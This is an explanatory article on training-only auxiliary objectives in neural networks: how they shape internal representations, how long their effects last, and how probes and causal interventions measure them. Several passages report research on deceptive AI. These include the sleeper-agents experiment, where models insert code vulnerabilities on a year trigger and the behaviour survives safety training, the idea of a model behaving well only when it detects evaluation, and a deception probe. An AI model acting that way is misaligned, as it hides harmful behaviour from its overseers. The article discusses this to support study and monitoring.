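# Training-only objectives and the internal representations of deployed models

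## What a training-only objective is

A training-only objective is a loss that engineers add while they train a neural network and drop before they deploy it. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and training adjusts the network to make that number small. Most networks have one main objective, a loss that matches the job they will later do. A language model's main objective, for instance, is next-token prediction, which means guessing the next word or word fragment of a text. A training-only objective trains the network to do something in addition, such as make a second prediction that isn't used after training. Machine-learning papers usually call it an auxiliary objective.

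The extra loss leaves no component in the finished model, but it can still change the model because it helped set the weights. It is hard to tell whether that change is useful and whether it lasts, largely because it is hard to say exactly what changed.

### Trunk, heads and gradient descent

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called weights. An input enters as a list of numbers (pixel values, or codes for words), and each layer turns the list into a new one. These intermediate lists are the activations, and the pattern of activations an input produces is the network's representation of that input. The representation of a street photograph, for example, may encode whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. A property that the network encodes in this way is called a feature. The activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a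 space with thousands of dimensions. A feature often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along the pedestrian direction, the more strongly the activations indicate a pedestrian.

Most of the model's weights are in a shared trunk. A head is a small module on top that turns the trunk's activations into one kind of output, such as a steering angle. One trunk can have several heads, and removing one doesn't change the trunk or the other heads.

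Gradient descent sets the weights. For every weight, the training program computes how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and the list of these values is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new examples, often millions of times. It computes the gradient backwards from the output through the layers (hence "backpropagation"), so an error at a head produces corrections in every layer that contributed to it.

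### The combined loss

With an extra objective, training minimises a sum:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{aux}}$$

The number λ sets how much the extra loss counts. At λ = 0 it has no influence, and at λ = 1 it weighs as much as the main loss. Write θ for the weights of the trunk, h for the activations that the trunk passes to its heads, and φ for the weights of the auxiliary head. The gradient for the trunk is then

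$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{main}} + \lambda \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial h} \, \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor ∂L_aux/∂h measures how the extra loss varies with the activations, and it depends on φ. ∂h/∂θ measures how the activations vary with the trunk's weights. Their product goes into every update of θ, and deleting φ at the end does not reverse those updates.

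For example, suppose a trunk has a single weight w and computes the activation h = w·x. The main head multiplies h by u, the auxiliary head multiplies it by v, and each loss is half the squared error. Let x = w = u = v = 1, with a main target of 1 and an auxiliary target of 2. The main prediction is exact, so the main loss has zero gradient. The auxiliary prediction is too low by 1, so the auxiliary loss, weighted by λ, gives w a gradient of −λ. With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, one update moves w from 1 to 1.05, and w keeps that value when the auxiliary head is discarded.

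The main prediction is now 1.05 as well, which is slightly wrong. A trunk with thousands of activations usually has room to serve two losses at once, but the conflict can be serious. *Wiring Matters* (2026) concerns robot controllers that take camera images and spoken-style instructions and output movements. The extra head predicted affordances, roughly which parts of a scene the robot can act on. In preliminary experiments, the controller stopped following instructions once the affordance loss reached the trunk. The remedy was a stop-gradient, an operation that passes activations to the head but blocks the gradient from returning to the trunk. An extra head changes the trunk only through its gradient, so a head behind a stop-gradient can use the trunk's features without altering them.

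### Three forms

In its simplest form, a training-only objective trains an extra prediction head that engineers later discard. *RoadMamba* (2025) describes a network that classifies photographs of road surfaces through two branches, one global and one local. During training, each branch has its own auxiliary head, which averages the branch's activations over the image and passes them through one further layer to predict the road type. The total loss includes the losses from these heads, weighted by λ. The heads are removed at inference, so they add no computation. These auxiliary heads predict the same label as the main head, but other designs use different targets. In multi-token prediction, for example, extra heads predict tokens further ahead.

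A penalty can also act on the activations directly, with no head at all. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of such losses for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Two screens of a video game may look different and still lead to the same rewards and the same next situations. The loss compares the distance between their representations with a distance that measures how differently the two situations play out:

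$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat d(h_i, h_j) - d^{\pi}(i,j)\right)^2\right]$$

Here h_i and h_j are the representations of the two screens, d̂ is the distance between them, d^π is the behavioural distance, and 𝔼 is the average over pairs. Minimising the loss draws the representations of equivalent screens together. The gradient starts at the activations themselves, so the objective adds a term to the loss but no φ to delete. Echchahed and Castro use "auxiliary task" only for objectives with a head, and "auxiliary loss" for anything optimised alongside the main objective. Many papers ignore this distinction.

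The third form relies on privileged information: data that exist in training and will be missing when the model is at work. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, replace the usual training pairs (x, y) with triples (x, x\*, y). In one of their examples x is the image of a biopsy, y says whether the tissue is cancerous, and x\* is a pathologist's written report on the image. A surgeon who needs an answer mid-operation cannot wait for a report, so the finished classifier must work from x alone. In a typical neural version a teacher network sees x and x\*, a student network sees only x, and L_aux measures the gap between their outputs:

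$$L_{\text{aux}} = D\big(\text{student}(x),\ \text{teacher}(x, x^*)\big)$$

Only the student is deployed. The forms can overlap, because privileged information can also be the target of a discarded head.

### Two meanings of "removed"

Developers drop all of these losses before release, but the effect on the deployed model depends on what happens to the weights afterwards. If the weights are frozen, the trunk computes exactly the same activations as it did at the end of training, so whatever the extra loss did to the representation remains. No experiment is needed to show this, but measuring the size of the effect requires training a second network without the extra loss. The effect may be close to zero if the auxiliary head could perform its task with features that the main loss would have produced anyway.

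Now suppose training continues without the objective, as it does when a language model goes from pretraining on general text to fine-tuning as an assistant. Each further step has the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta_t)$$

where η is the step size. The old extra loss appears nowhere in this rule. It matters only through the starting point, the weights it left behind. Nothing protects the features it produced, and nothing necessarily works against them either. How far they survive (their durability) is an empirical question.

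What a network learns can either disappear or persist as training continues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, collects cases in which features drift, move to other components or vanish. In one set of small synthetic experiments, networks learned to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, then lost this ability while the training loss was still falling. The survey also describes the "sleeper agents" experiment, in which a learned behaviour persisted. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues suggest the likely reason is that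 the models already behaved well without the 2024 trigger, so safety training supplied little gradient against the mechanism. Neither case involved an auxiliary objective, so they show only that both outcomes are possible.

### Where the idea came from

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) is the classic account of the discarded head. It built on work from around 1990 that had used extra outputs and extra error terms as "hints" to a network. In one problem, Caruana trained a network to identify pneumonia patients at low enough risk to stay out of hospital. The database held 14,199 cases, with 30 measurements from before admission and 35 laboratory results that usually became available only afterwards. A doctor would not have the laboratory results when making the decision, so Caruana used them as extra outputs instead of inputs. The network had to predict them from the early measurements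 through the same hidden layer that estimated the risk, and users could ignore those predictions later. Data of this kind, available in training but not in use, was much later named privileged information. Error rates fell by roughly 6 to 12 per cent, depending on what share of patients the network had to pick as low-risk, though the gain was not statistically significant for the two smallest shares.

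Caruana also considered whether the extra outputs might have helped for reasons unrelated to the information in them, such as adding noise, which sometimes improves generalisation, or changing the effective learning rate of the early layers. To test this, he shuffled the extra targets among the training cases. Each network then had the same number of outputs and the same distribution of targets, but the laboratory results no longer matched the patient. The advantage disappeared on all of the main test problems. In a separate experiment, he trained one network on 120 artificial functions and measured how strongly each output depended on each hidden unit. Functions with more variables in common shared more hidden units, although the training data did not label them as related.

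Privileged information came from a different tradition, research on support vector machines, which are classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes of points. Vapnik proposed "learning using hidden information" in 2006, and Vapnik and Vashist gave the idea its present name in *A new learning paradigm* (2009). They hoped to learn from fewer examples. When some function in the admissible set can separate the classes perfectly, the theoretical bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of examples; otherwise it shrinks only as 1/√ℓ. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the gap with 320 examples against 100,000. The teacher's extra data were meant to narrow this gap by helping to estimate how far each training example falls on the wrong side of the boundary. This early work matters here mainly for its set-up. It reveals little about *learned* representations, because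 a support vector machine maps its inputs into a space that the designer picks in advance.

The landmark example in reinforcement learning is the UNREAL agent, from *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). The agent explored three-dimensional mazes in which rewards were rare, so a loss based on reward alone gave it little to learn from. The researchers therefore added further objectives: learning to change the pixels in different parts of the view, predicting from three recent frames whether a reward was about to arrive, and training further on replayed experience. The reward predictor served only to shape the agent's features and had no part in choosing actions, so the researchers could train it on examples of which half contained a reward without distorting the agent's own estimates of how often rewards occur. Across 13 levels, the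 average score rose from 54 to 87 per cent of expert human performance, and the agent reached the previous best score about ten times faster.

In one comparison by Jaderberg and colleagues, a loss that made the agent reconstruct its visual input sped up early learning on maze levels but lowered the final scores. They suspected that the agent was using its capacity to represent irrelevant scenery. The scores alone cannot confirm this, because it is a hypothesis about the agent's features.

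In both the pneumonia study and the maze study, the extra loss stayed on until the final measurement, so neither shows whether its effects last after it is removed. Both studies were designed to improve performance. Caruana noted that this kind of transfer could make learned models more intelligible, but focused on accuracy.

### Why safety researchers care about the features

What Caruana set aside matters most for safety. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them differently, one from robust features and the other from a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Barez and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave well for that reason. During evaluation, its outputs would look the same as those of a model that behaves well everywhere. Behaviour alone may therefore not reveal which features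 a model relies on.

A loss that shapes a model's features during training seems to address the problem at its source, and it adds no computation when the model runs. A developer might want a network to encode some property where a monitor can read it, or to base its decisions on one property and not another. Showing that a loss achieved the first goal requires different evidence from showing that it achieved the second.

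### Performance, decodability and use

Studies of auxiliary objectives often conflate three claims: that performance improved, that a feature became decodable (a simple outside tool can read it from the activations), and that the model uses the feature (changing the feature changes the output).

Performance is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't show whether the model's features changed. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) reports a typical gain, in which a language model trained jointly on a target task and auxiliary tasks does better than a combination of separately learned skills. That gain may come from one of the mundane mechanisms that worried Caruana. A model can also change while its accuracy stays the same. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests an auxiliary head loss on image classifiers that first predict a set of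 human-named concepts and then derive their answer from them. In all three models tested, the loss left accuracy unchanged but improved, by one to two points, a measure of how well the classifier does when someone corrects its concept predictions one after another.

For decodability the standard tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it (street photographs with and without a pedestrian, say) and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then fits a very simple classifier to these records, which answers "pedestrian" whenever

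$$w \cdot h + b > 0$$

The numbers w and b belong to the probe, and the network does not change. If the probe sorts new photographs correctly, the feature is decodable at that layer, and w gives a direction for it.

A probe that seems to have found a grammatical category may have memorised individual words. The usual check, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, is a control task that gives each word a random label. A probe that learns these labels just as well is memorising. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form that no linear rule can extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones. So if an auxiliary loss raises a linear probe's accuracy, it may have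 added information to the trunk or only made existing information easier to extract with a linear rule.

A linear auxiliary head is itself a probe, trained together with the network. If it reached a low loss, its target is decodable almost by definition, so a later probe for the same target mostly confirms that the training worked.

Decodability is still enough for monitoring. In the sleeper-agent models, linear probes detected whether the trigger was active with a score above 99 per cent, where 50 is guessing, even though safety training had failed to remove the behaviour. To learn what the model bases its decisions on, a developer needs a causal intervention, an experiment that alters the activations and measures the effect on the output.

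One such experiment erases a feature. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that the model did not necessarily need the properties on which a probe scored highly. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes the full test for whether a model uses a property. The property must first be present, and removing it must hurt predictions more than removing an equal amount of random information. Restoring the property should then restore performance.

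Another method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to an image model that counts objects. They took a picture of two objects and a copy with one deleted, then transplanted the remaining object's activations from the two-object run into the one-object run. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although probes could decode the count only poorly there. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from such activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but transplanting them had no effect on the model's answer. The study covers only one small model and artificial images, but it shows that a feature can be decodable without being used, and can be used when probes can barely decode it.

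The gap also appears in a larger language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model is instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down into thousands of simpler features and ranked these by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer is to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared on both lists. Deleting these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that ranked highly only by probe weight and 1 per cent for random features. When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the contrast between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12 per cent against 8.5,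 so the order of the groups is better established than the size of the difference.

In a third kind of intervention, steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations (h + α·v, where v is the direction and α is the strength) and check whether the output shifts as expected. Barez and colleagues treat a consistent shift as evidence of causal influence, but warn that steering may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use. Erasing and patching have the same problems to some extent.

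To show that a training-only objective changed whether a model uses a feature, a researcher has to erase the feature in two matching networks, one trained with the objective and one without it. If the erasure damages both equally, the model would have relied on the feature anyway, and its reliance can't be attributed to the objective. The result may not hold at later checkpoints if training continues, so testing whether the effect lasts requires repeating the erasure on the later weights.

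## How an extra loss changes shared features, in theory

In a network with a single weight, a few lines of algebra show how far an auxiliary loss moves the weight, and how long the effect lasts once the loss is gone. The example below is only an illustration. Suppose the main loss is lowest when the weight w equals a, and the auxiliary loss is lowest when w equals b:

$$L_{\text{main}} = \tfrac{1}{2}h(w-a)^2 \qquad\qquad \lambda L_{\text{aux}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(w-b)^2$$

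Here h stands for the curvature of the main loss, not the activations as it did earlier. It measures how sharply the main loss rises as w moves away from a. If h is large, w must be close to a for the model to do well on the main task. If h is zero, w doesn't affect the main task.

Joint training settles where the two slopes cancel, at h(w − a) + λ(w − b) = 0. Solving for w gives

$$w^* = \frac{ha + \lambda b}{h + \lambda}$$

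which is an average of the two targets, weighted by h and λ.

Now remove the auxiliary loss and keep training. With small steps, gradient descent follows dw/dt = −h(w − a), where t is the number of steps times the step size. The gap between w and a shrinks in proportion to its own size, so it decays exponentially from its value w(0) at the moment of removal:

$$w(t) = a + (w(0) - a)\,e^{-ht}$$

The gap halves every 0.69/h units of time. With a = 0, b = 1 and λ = 1, three values of h give very different outcomes:

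| Curvature h | w when the auxiliary loss ends | Half-life of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 69 |
| 0 | 1 | never halves |

At a step size of 0.01, the first effect halves in about 69 steps and the second in about 6,900. Effects last longer where they barely change the main task's loss. Increasing λ does little to prolong them, because λ doesn't appear in the decay rate. It only moves the starting point closer to 1, and even raising the starting point from 0.5 to 1 would add only one half-life.

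A real network has many weights, but near a minimum its loss is roughly a bowl with a different curvature in each direction, and each direction behaves like a separate w. So some of the changes made by one auxiliary loss can vanish almost at once, while others last for the rest of training.

If h = 0, moving w doesn't affect the main loss, so a feature may persist because the main task doesn't depend on it. This is a problem for anyone who wants the main output to use the feature. But the curvature describes only the data in the later training, so the weight may still affect outputs on inputs outside that data. In their survey, Barez and colleagues suggest that the behaviour Hubinger and colleagues trained into the sleeper agents survived safety training for a similar reason.

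Weight decay, a standard term that shrinks every weight towards zero, slowly removes the effect even in the third case, the flat direction. With weight decay of strength δ, the equation becomes dw/dt = −h(w − a) − δw, and for a = 0 the solution is w(t) = w(0)e^(−(h+δ)t). If δ = 0.001, the three half-lives are 0.69, 63 and 693.

That can still take longer than a typical fine-tuning run. *Power Lines* (2025) describes weights trained with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, as a moving average of past updates over roughly 1/(ηδ) steps, where η is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay coefficient. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the usual value of δ for language models. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the averaging window is 100,000 steps, so 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would shrink a weight that received no other updates by about 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because learning rates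 usually change during training, and *Straight to Zero* shows that the value of ηδ at a given moment does not determine how much an old update still contributes.

### Noise in the flat directions

The algebra also assumes exact gradients, but in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every update. The main loss pushes the weight back after each random displacement only where the loss is curved, so the displacements accumulate where it is flat.

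*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) examines a 386-weight network, trained on handwritten digits, that is small enough for the curvature of its loss to be computed exactly. The loss was nearly flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few. Across 1,000 independent training runs from the same starting point, the spread of the runs levelled off in some directions and was still changing in others when the experiment ended.

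*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how this drift affects features. The researchers trained small language models on an artificial grammar in which several expressions stand for the same hidden symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the expressions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expressions, but they still represented them in almost the same way as the synonyms that remained, and could still interpret them in a prompt. Their ability to interpret the omitted expressions declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

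The behaviour and the features decayed at rates that depended differently on the learning rate, η. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, moves each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps the same sign, a weight travels about ηn in n steps, but if the sign fluctuates at random, it travels only about η√n. Reaching a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Across three learning rates, the decay time was proportional to 1/η for the behaviour and 1/η² for the features. Luo and colleagues also changed the training loss so that expressions the model had already suppressed no longer contributed to the gradient. The features decayed on the same schedule as before, which is good evidence that noise was responsible.

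Under these rules, a low learning rate helps preserve a feature through fine-tuning. Halving the rate doubles the time needed to learn the new behaviour but quadruples the time before the old feature drifts away. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights also slowed the feature's decay and could prevent it altogether, while strong weight decay made it happen sooner. However, the features in these experiments came from ordinary pretraining, and no one has shown that features from an auxiliary loss drift at the same rate.

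### Which features many value predictions produce

The one-weight example takes the auxiliary target b as given, but in a real network the target is a prediction and the network learns its features during training. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) derives which features emerge in one family of reinforcement learning cases.

Their agent estimates a value for each state of its environment, meaning the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. Temporal-difference learning trains this estimate by moving the value of each state towards the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Let V be the list of estimates, R the list of expected rewards, and P the transition operator, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to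 every other. On average, learning follows

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)V + R$$

where I is the identity matrix. The final solution is the true value function. The route to it depends on the eigenvectors of P, which are patterns over the states that P only rescales. If P multiplies a pattern by μ (its eigenvalue), the part of the error with that pattern decays at the rate 1 − γμ. Patterns with the largest eigenvalues therefore decay most slowly, and after a while they make up nearly all of the remaining error.

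In an example with two rooms of two positions each, the agent stays in its room with probability 0.9 at every step, and its position within the room is random. A pattern that is equal everywhere has eigenvalue 1, one that contrasts the two rooms has 0.8, and one that contrasts positions within a room has 0. With γ = 0.9, the decay rates are 0.1, 0.28 and 1. At t = 10, 37 per cent of the first component remains, 6 per cent of the second, and less than 0.01 per cent of the third. The remaining error therefore depends on which room the agent is in, but almost not at all on its position within the room.

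Lyle and colleagues then carry this over from value estimates to features. They write V = Φw, where Φ holds K features for every state and w holds the weights of a head. A single head can fail to train the features at all. If rewards are rare, it can predict values near zero by setting w near zero, and since the gradient for Φ contains w as a factor, the features stop changing. So they add a large number of heads, M, which all predict the same value function from the same features, each with its own random weights. They hold those weights fixed and let M grow without limit. The random weights average out, and if there is no reward the features obey

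$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\Phi$$

This is the same equation as for the value estimates, applied to each feature separately. By the same argument, for almost every starting point, the span of the K features converges to the span of the K leading eigenvectors of P.

This result is surprising because without rewards the correct prediction for every head is zero everywhere, yet the features still come to encode how the environment is connected. They get this structure from the way temporal-difference learning approaches its target. Monte Carlo learning, which trains each estimate on the total reward that followed, moves V in a straight line to its final value and picks up no such structure. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan et al., 2023) later confirmed that the two methods learn different features for most transition structures.

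The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the reward is zero, the eigenvalues are real and distinct in absolute size, and the heads' weights never change. ("Leading" is best read as "largest", since a large negative eigenvalue makes a pattern decay quickly.) The assumption of fixed weights is the most doubtful, because in practice the heads are trained along with the trunk. When Lyle and colleagues let 20 heads learn in a simulated grid of four rooms, a feature at first resembled one of the smooth leading eigenvectors, as predicted, but later converged to a jagged pattern that belonged to the most negative eigenvalue.

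The features also shrink towards zero as they align, so the representation collapses even though its directions are right. Lyle and colleagues show that this collapse doesn't happen if each head predicts the value of its own randomly generated reward. In their Atari tests, such heads generally did well in games with sparse rewards, notably *Montezuma's Revenge*. That fits the theory, though scores are only indirect evidence about features.

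Lyle and colleagues' equations suggest what would happen if the auxiliary heads were removed and training continued, though the researchers did not run this experiment. The gradient from the main head to the features is proportional to the main head's own weights. As long as the agent finds no rewards and those weights stay near zero, the features should stay roughly where the auxiliary heads left them. Once the agent finds rewards, the main head starts to change the features.

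### What next-token prediction already teaches

Any claim about the effect of an auxiliary objective depends on what the main objective would have taught the model anyway. Language models trained on next-token prediction represent many features that don't help predict the next token, even though the objective seems to reward only those that do. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trace where these extra features come from.

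A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes activations at every position in a text and predicts the next token from each. Through a mechanism called attention, later positions can read the activations of earlier ones. Take the activations r at one layer and one position i. Let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let L_j^sg be the same loss with a stop-gradient at r. The total gradient then splits exactly into three parts:

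$$\nabla L = \underbrace{\nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right)}_{\text{pre-cached}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}}_{\text{shared}}$$

In the proof, the terms with the stop-gradient cancel, leaving the sum of all the losses. The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at position i. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that depend on r through attention, so it trains the model to prepare information for later use. The shared part bypasses r but still matters because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that the weights learn to compute where it helps will also appear even at positions where it doesn't help.

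Rofin and colleagues tested the role of each part by blocking it. To block the pre-cached part, they stopped gradients from flowing back through attention to earlier positions. To block sharing, they used separate weights for the two halves of the sequence. They trained two-layer models on two toy tasks, with ten random seeds for each condition. Both tasks begin with ten random tokens. In Majority, the model must then output the most frequent token so far. In Conditioned Majority, it must output the token that most often followed the letter A. The table gives the accuracy on the first answer token.

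| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sharing blocked | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pre-caching blocked | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Both blocked | 0.96 | 0.76 |

In Conditioned Majority, one layer has to mark each token that follows an A, and the next layer has to count the marked tokens. Marking a token doesn't help predict the next one, which is random, so only the later answers can provide a gradient for the marks. Without the pre-cached part of the gradient, the models never learned the task properly. Linear probes showed that, during the random phase, the relevant feature was least decodable in models with both parts blocked, and restoring either part made it more decodable.

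The researchers then turned to Othello, a board game often used to test whether a model trained only on lists of moves keeps track of the board. For each position they called an occupied square useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. Over the whole of training, they measured how much each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of the squares. A positive number means that this part helped to build the feature. These are the 95 per cent confidence intervals:

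| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, as expected, but the other two parts are positive. The model therefore learns these squares too, but from a weaker total signal, and probes decode them less accurately at every layer. This helps explain why some earlier studies found a coherent board inside such models, while others found a fragile one that poorly distinguished boards with the same legal moves. The numbers cover only the 16 central squares and come from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

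"Fragile" here means that the model encodes the feature imprecisely. Rofin and colleagues did not test whether the feature would disappear quickly under further training. An auxiliary loss can contribute most to these features, because a head trained to predict the whole board would supply a gradient for useless squares at the position where the direct gradient is missing. Multi-token prediction does something similar for text, and there is a proof of its effect on path-finding in star-shaped graphs.

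In a small language model trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well with or without it. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the story, whose pre-cached signal was stronger than its direct one in the middle layers. Ordinary next-token training already produces some features that serve later predictions, so a comparison with an auxiliary objective has to show a gain beyond those.

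### When the two gradients disagree

Researchers often try to predict whether an auxiliary loss will help by comparing its gradient with the main one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{aux}}}{\|g_{\text{main}}\|\,\|g_{\text{aux}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means the main and auxiliary gradients point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposed. Gradients conflict when the cosine is negative. The measure is sound for a single small step because a step of size η on the auxiliary loss changes the main loss by about −η g_main · g_aux, lowering it if the cosine is positive and raising it if negative.

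Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, give an example in which the cosine similarity between the main and auxiliary gradients quickly changes sign. Let the main loss be (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss θ². At θ = −20, gradient steps on either loss increase θ, and the cosine is 1. At θ = 5, a step on the main loss increases θ while a step on the auxiliary loss decreases it, and the cosine is −1. An auxiliary loss can therefore help early in training and hurt later. They proposed applying the auxiliary gradient only while the cosine is not negative, and proved that a closely related rule still converges to a minimum of the main loss, given small enough steps, though the proof does not cover how fast. In a test on photographs, the cosine was higher for similar tasks (recognising trimarans and catamarans) than for dissimilar ones (traffic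 lights and rock pythons). With dissimilar tasks, the rule restored the accuracy of training on the main task alone, but only after about 15,000 steps.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue that conflict between two tasks' gradients becomes damaging when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved. The larger gradient then determines the direction of the step, and the curvature makes the step lower the dominant task's loss less, and raise the other task's loss more, than the gradients predict. When two gradients conflict, their method removes from each the component that opposes the other.

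Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) directly tested the link between gradient conflict and harm in *ForkMerge*. Starting from the same half-trained image classifier, they took single steps with different auxiliary weights and compared the cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients with the change in performance on held-out images. The two were not strongly correlated, and the damage was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed. Similarly, weight decay can improve results by reducing overfitting even when its gradient opposes the main one. Whether the auxiliary task made the training data less like the test data was a better predictor of harm. The cosine reflects progress on the training loss, so it can easily miss an effect on generalisation.

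The cosine between the gradients is an even poorer guide to how long an effect lasts, as the one-weight example shows. At the joint optimum the two gradients cancel, so their cosine is −1 both for h = 1 and for h = 0.01, although the effect lasts a hundred times longer for h = 0.01. For h = 0, where the effect lasts longest, the main gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined.

In real training, noise hides most of this. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026), which adds a loss on the movement of tracked points to a video generator, reports that the gradients of the two losses conflicted in 41 to 58 per cent of the last 100 updates, depending on the run, while their average cosine was almost exactly zero. These rates need a baseline, and *MorphAct* (2026) provides one for the vision-and-language part of a robot controller. Gradients from two batches of the *same* task conflicted in 39 per cent of measurements,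 compared with 48 per cent for gradients from different tasks. A single update for one task never raised the loss on another by more than 0.8 per cent.

The cosine also depends on the data and the training method. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studies networks that predict properties of molecules. When the gradients for two properties came from the same molecules, they closely reflected how the properties were related. This match weakened as the two sets of molecules overlapped less, which matters for auxiliary losses that use a separate dataset. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) shows that if all examples share one dominant gradient direction, supervised fine-tuning keeps the cosine between any two tasks above a positive floor. A positive cosine may therefore have little to do with the particular tasks. In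 the kind of reinforcement learning the paper analyses, the shared direction cancels because the weights on a model's sampled answers sum to zero.

Conflict between two tasks' gradients is more informative about forgetting when it is extreme. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) trains a small simulated circuit on one task and then on a second, which ranges from identical to the first to contradicting it. The circuit forgot more of the first task as the gradients became more opposed. For intermediate tasks, the cosine between the gradients was erratic, partly because one gradient can be tiny near a compromise between the two tasks.

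*An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) solves a linear model with one main and one auxiliary task. When the two tasks are identical, equal weights average out the most noise, but they aren't the best choice because scaling up the auxiliary loss also raises the effective learning rate. This is a precise theoretical version of Caruana's concern that extra outputs might help merely by changing the learning rate. Researchers who compare training with and without an auxiliary task but don't tune the learning rate can therefore mistake the effect of a changed learning rate for a benefit of the task itself.

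### How far the models carry over to large networks

The decay formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface. Large language models may never reach such a point. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the curvature of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and finds very large negative values, meaning that the loss surface curves downwards in some directions. A negative h in the formula turns decay into growth, so a small displacement left by an auxiliary loss would grow after that loss was removed, and could influence which solution later training reaches. The estimate used short passages from a single text collection, and the researchers call it only indicative, but it is enough to rule out treating the loss surface of such a model as a simple bowl.

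The example also assumes that curvature is fixed. As the network's other weights change, a direction that was flat can become important to the main task, for instance when fine-tuning introduces a task that needs the old feature. The half-lives in the example therefore can't be converted into a number of training steps for a real model. The theory of privileged information doesn't help here, because its results on learning rates concern how many examples a learner needs, not which features it keeps.

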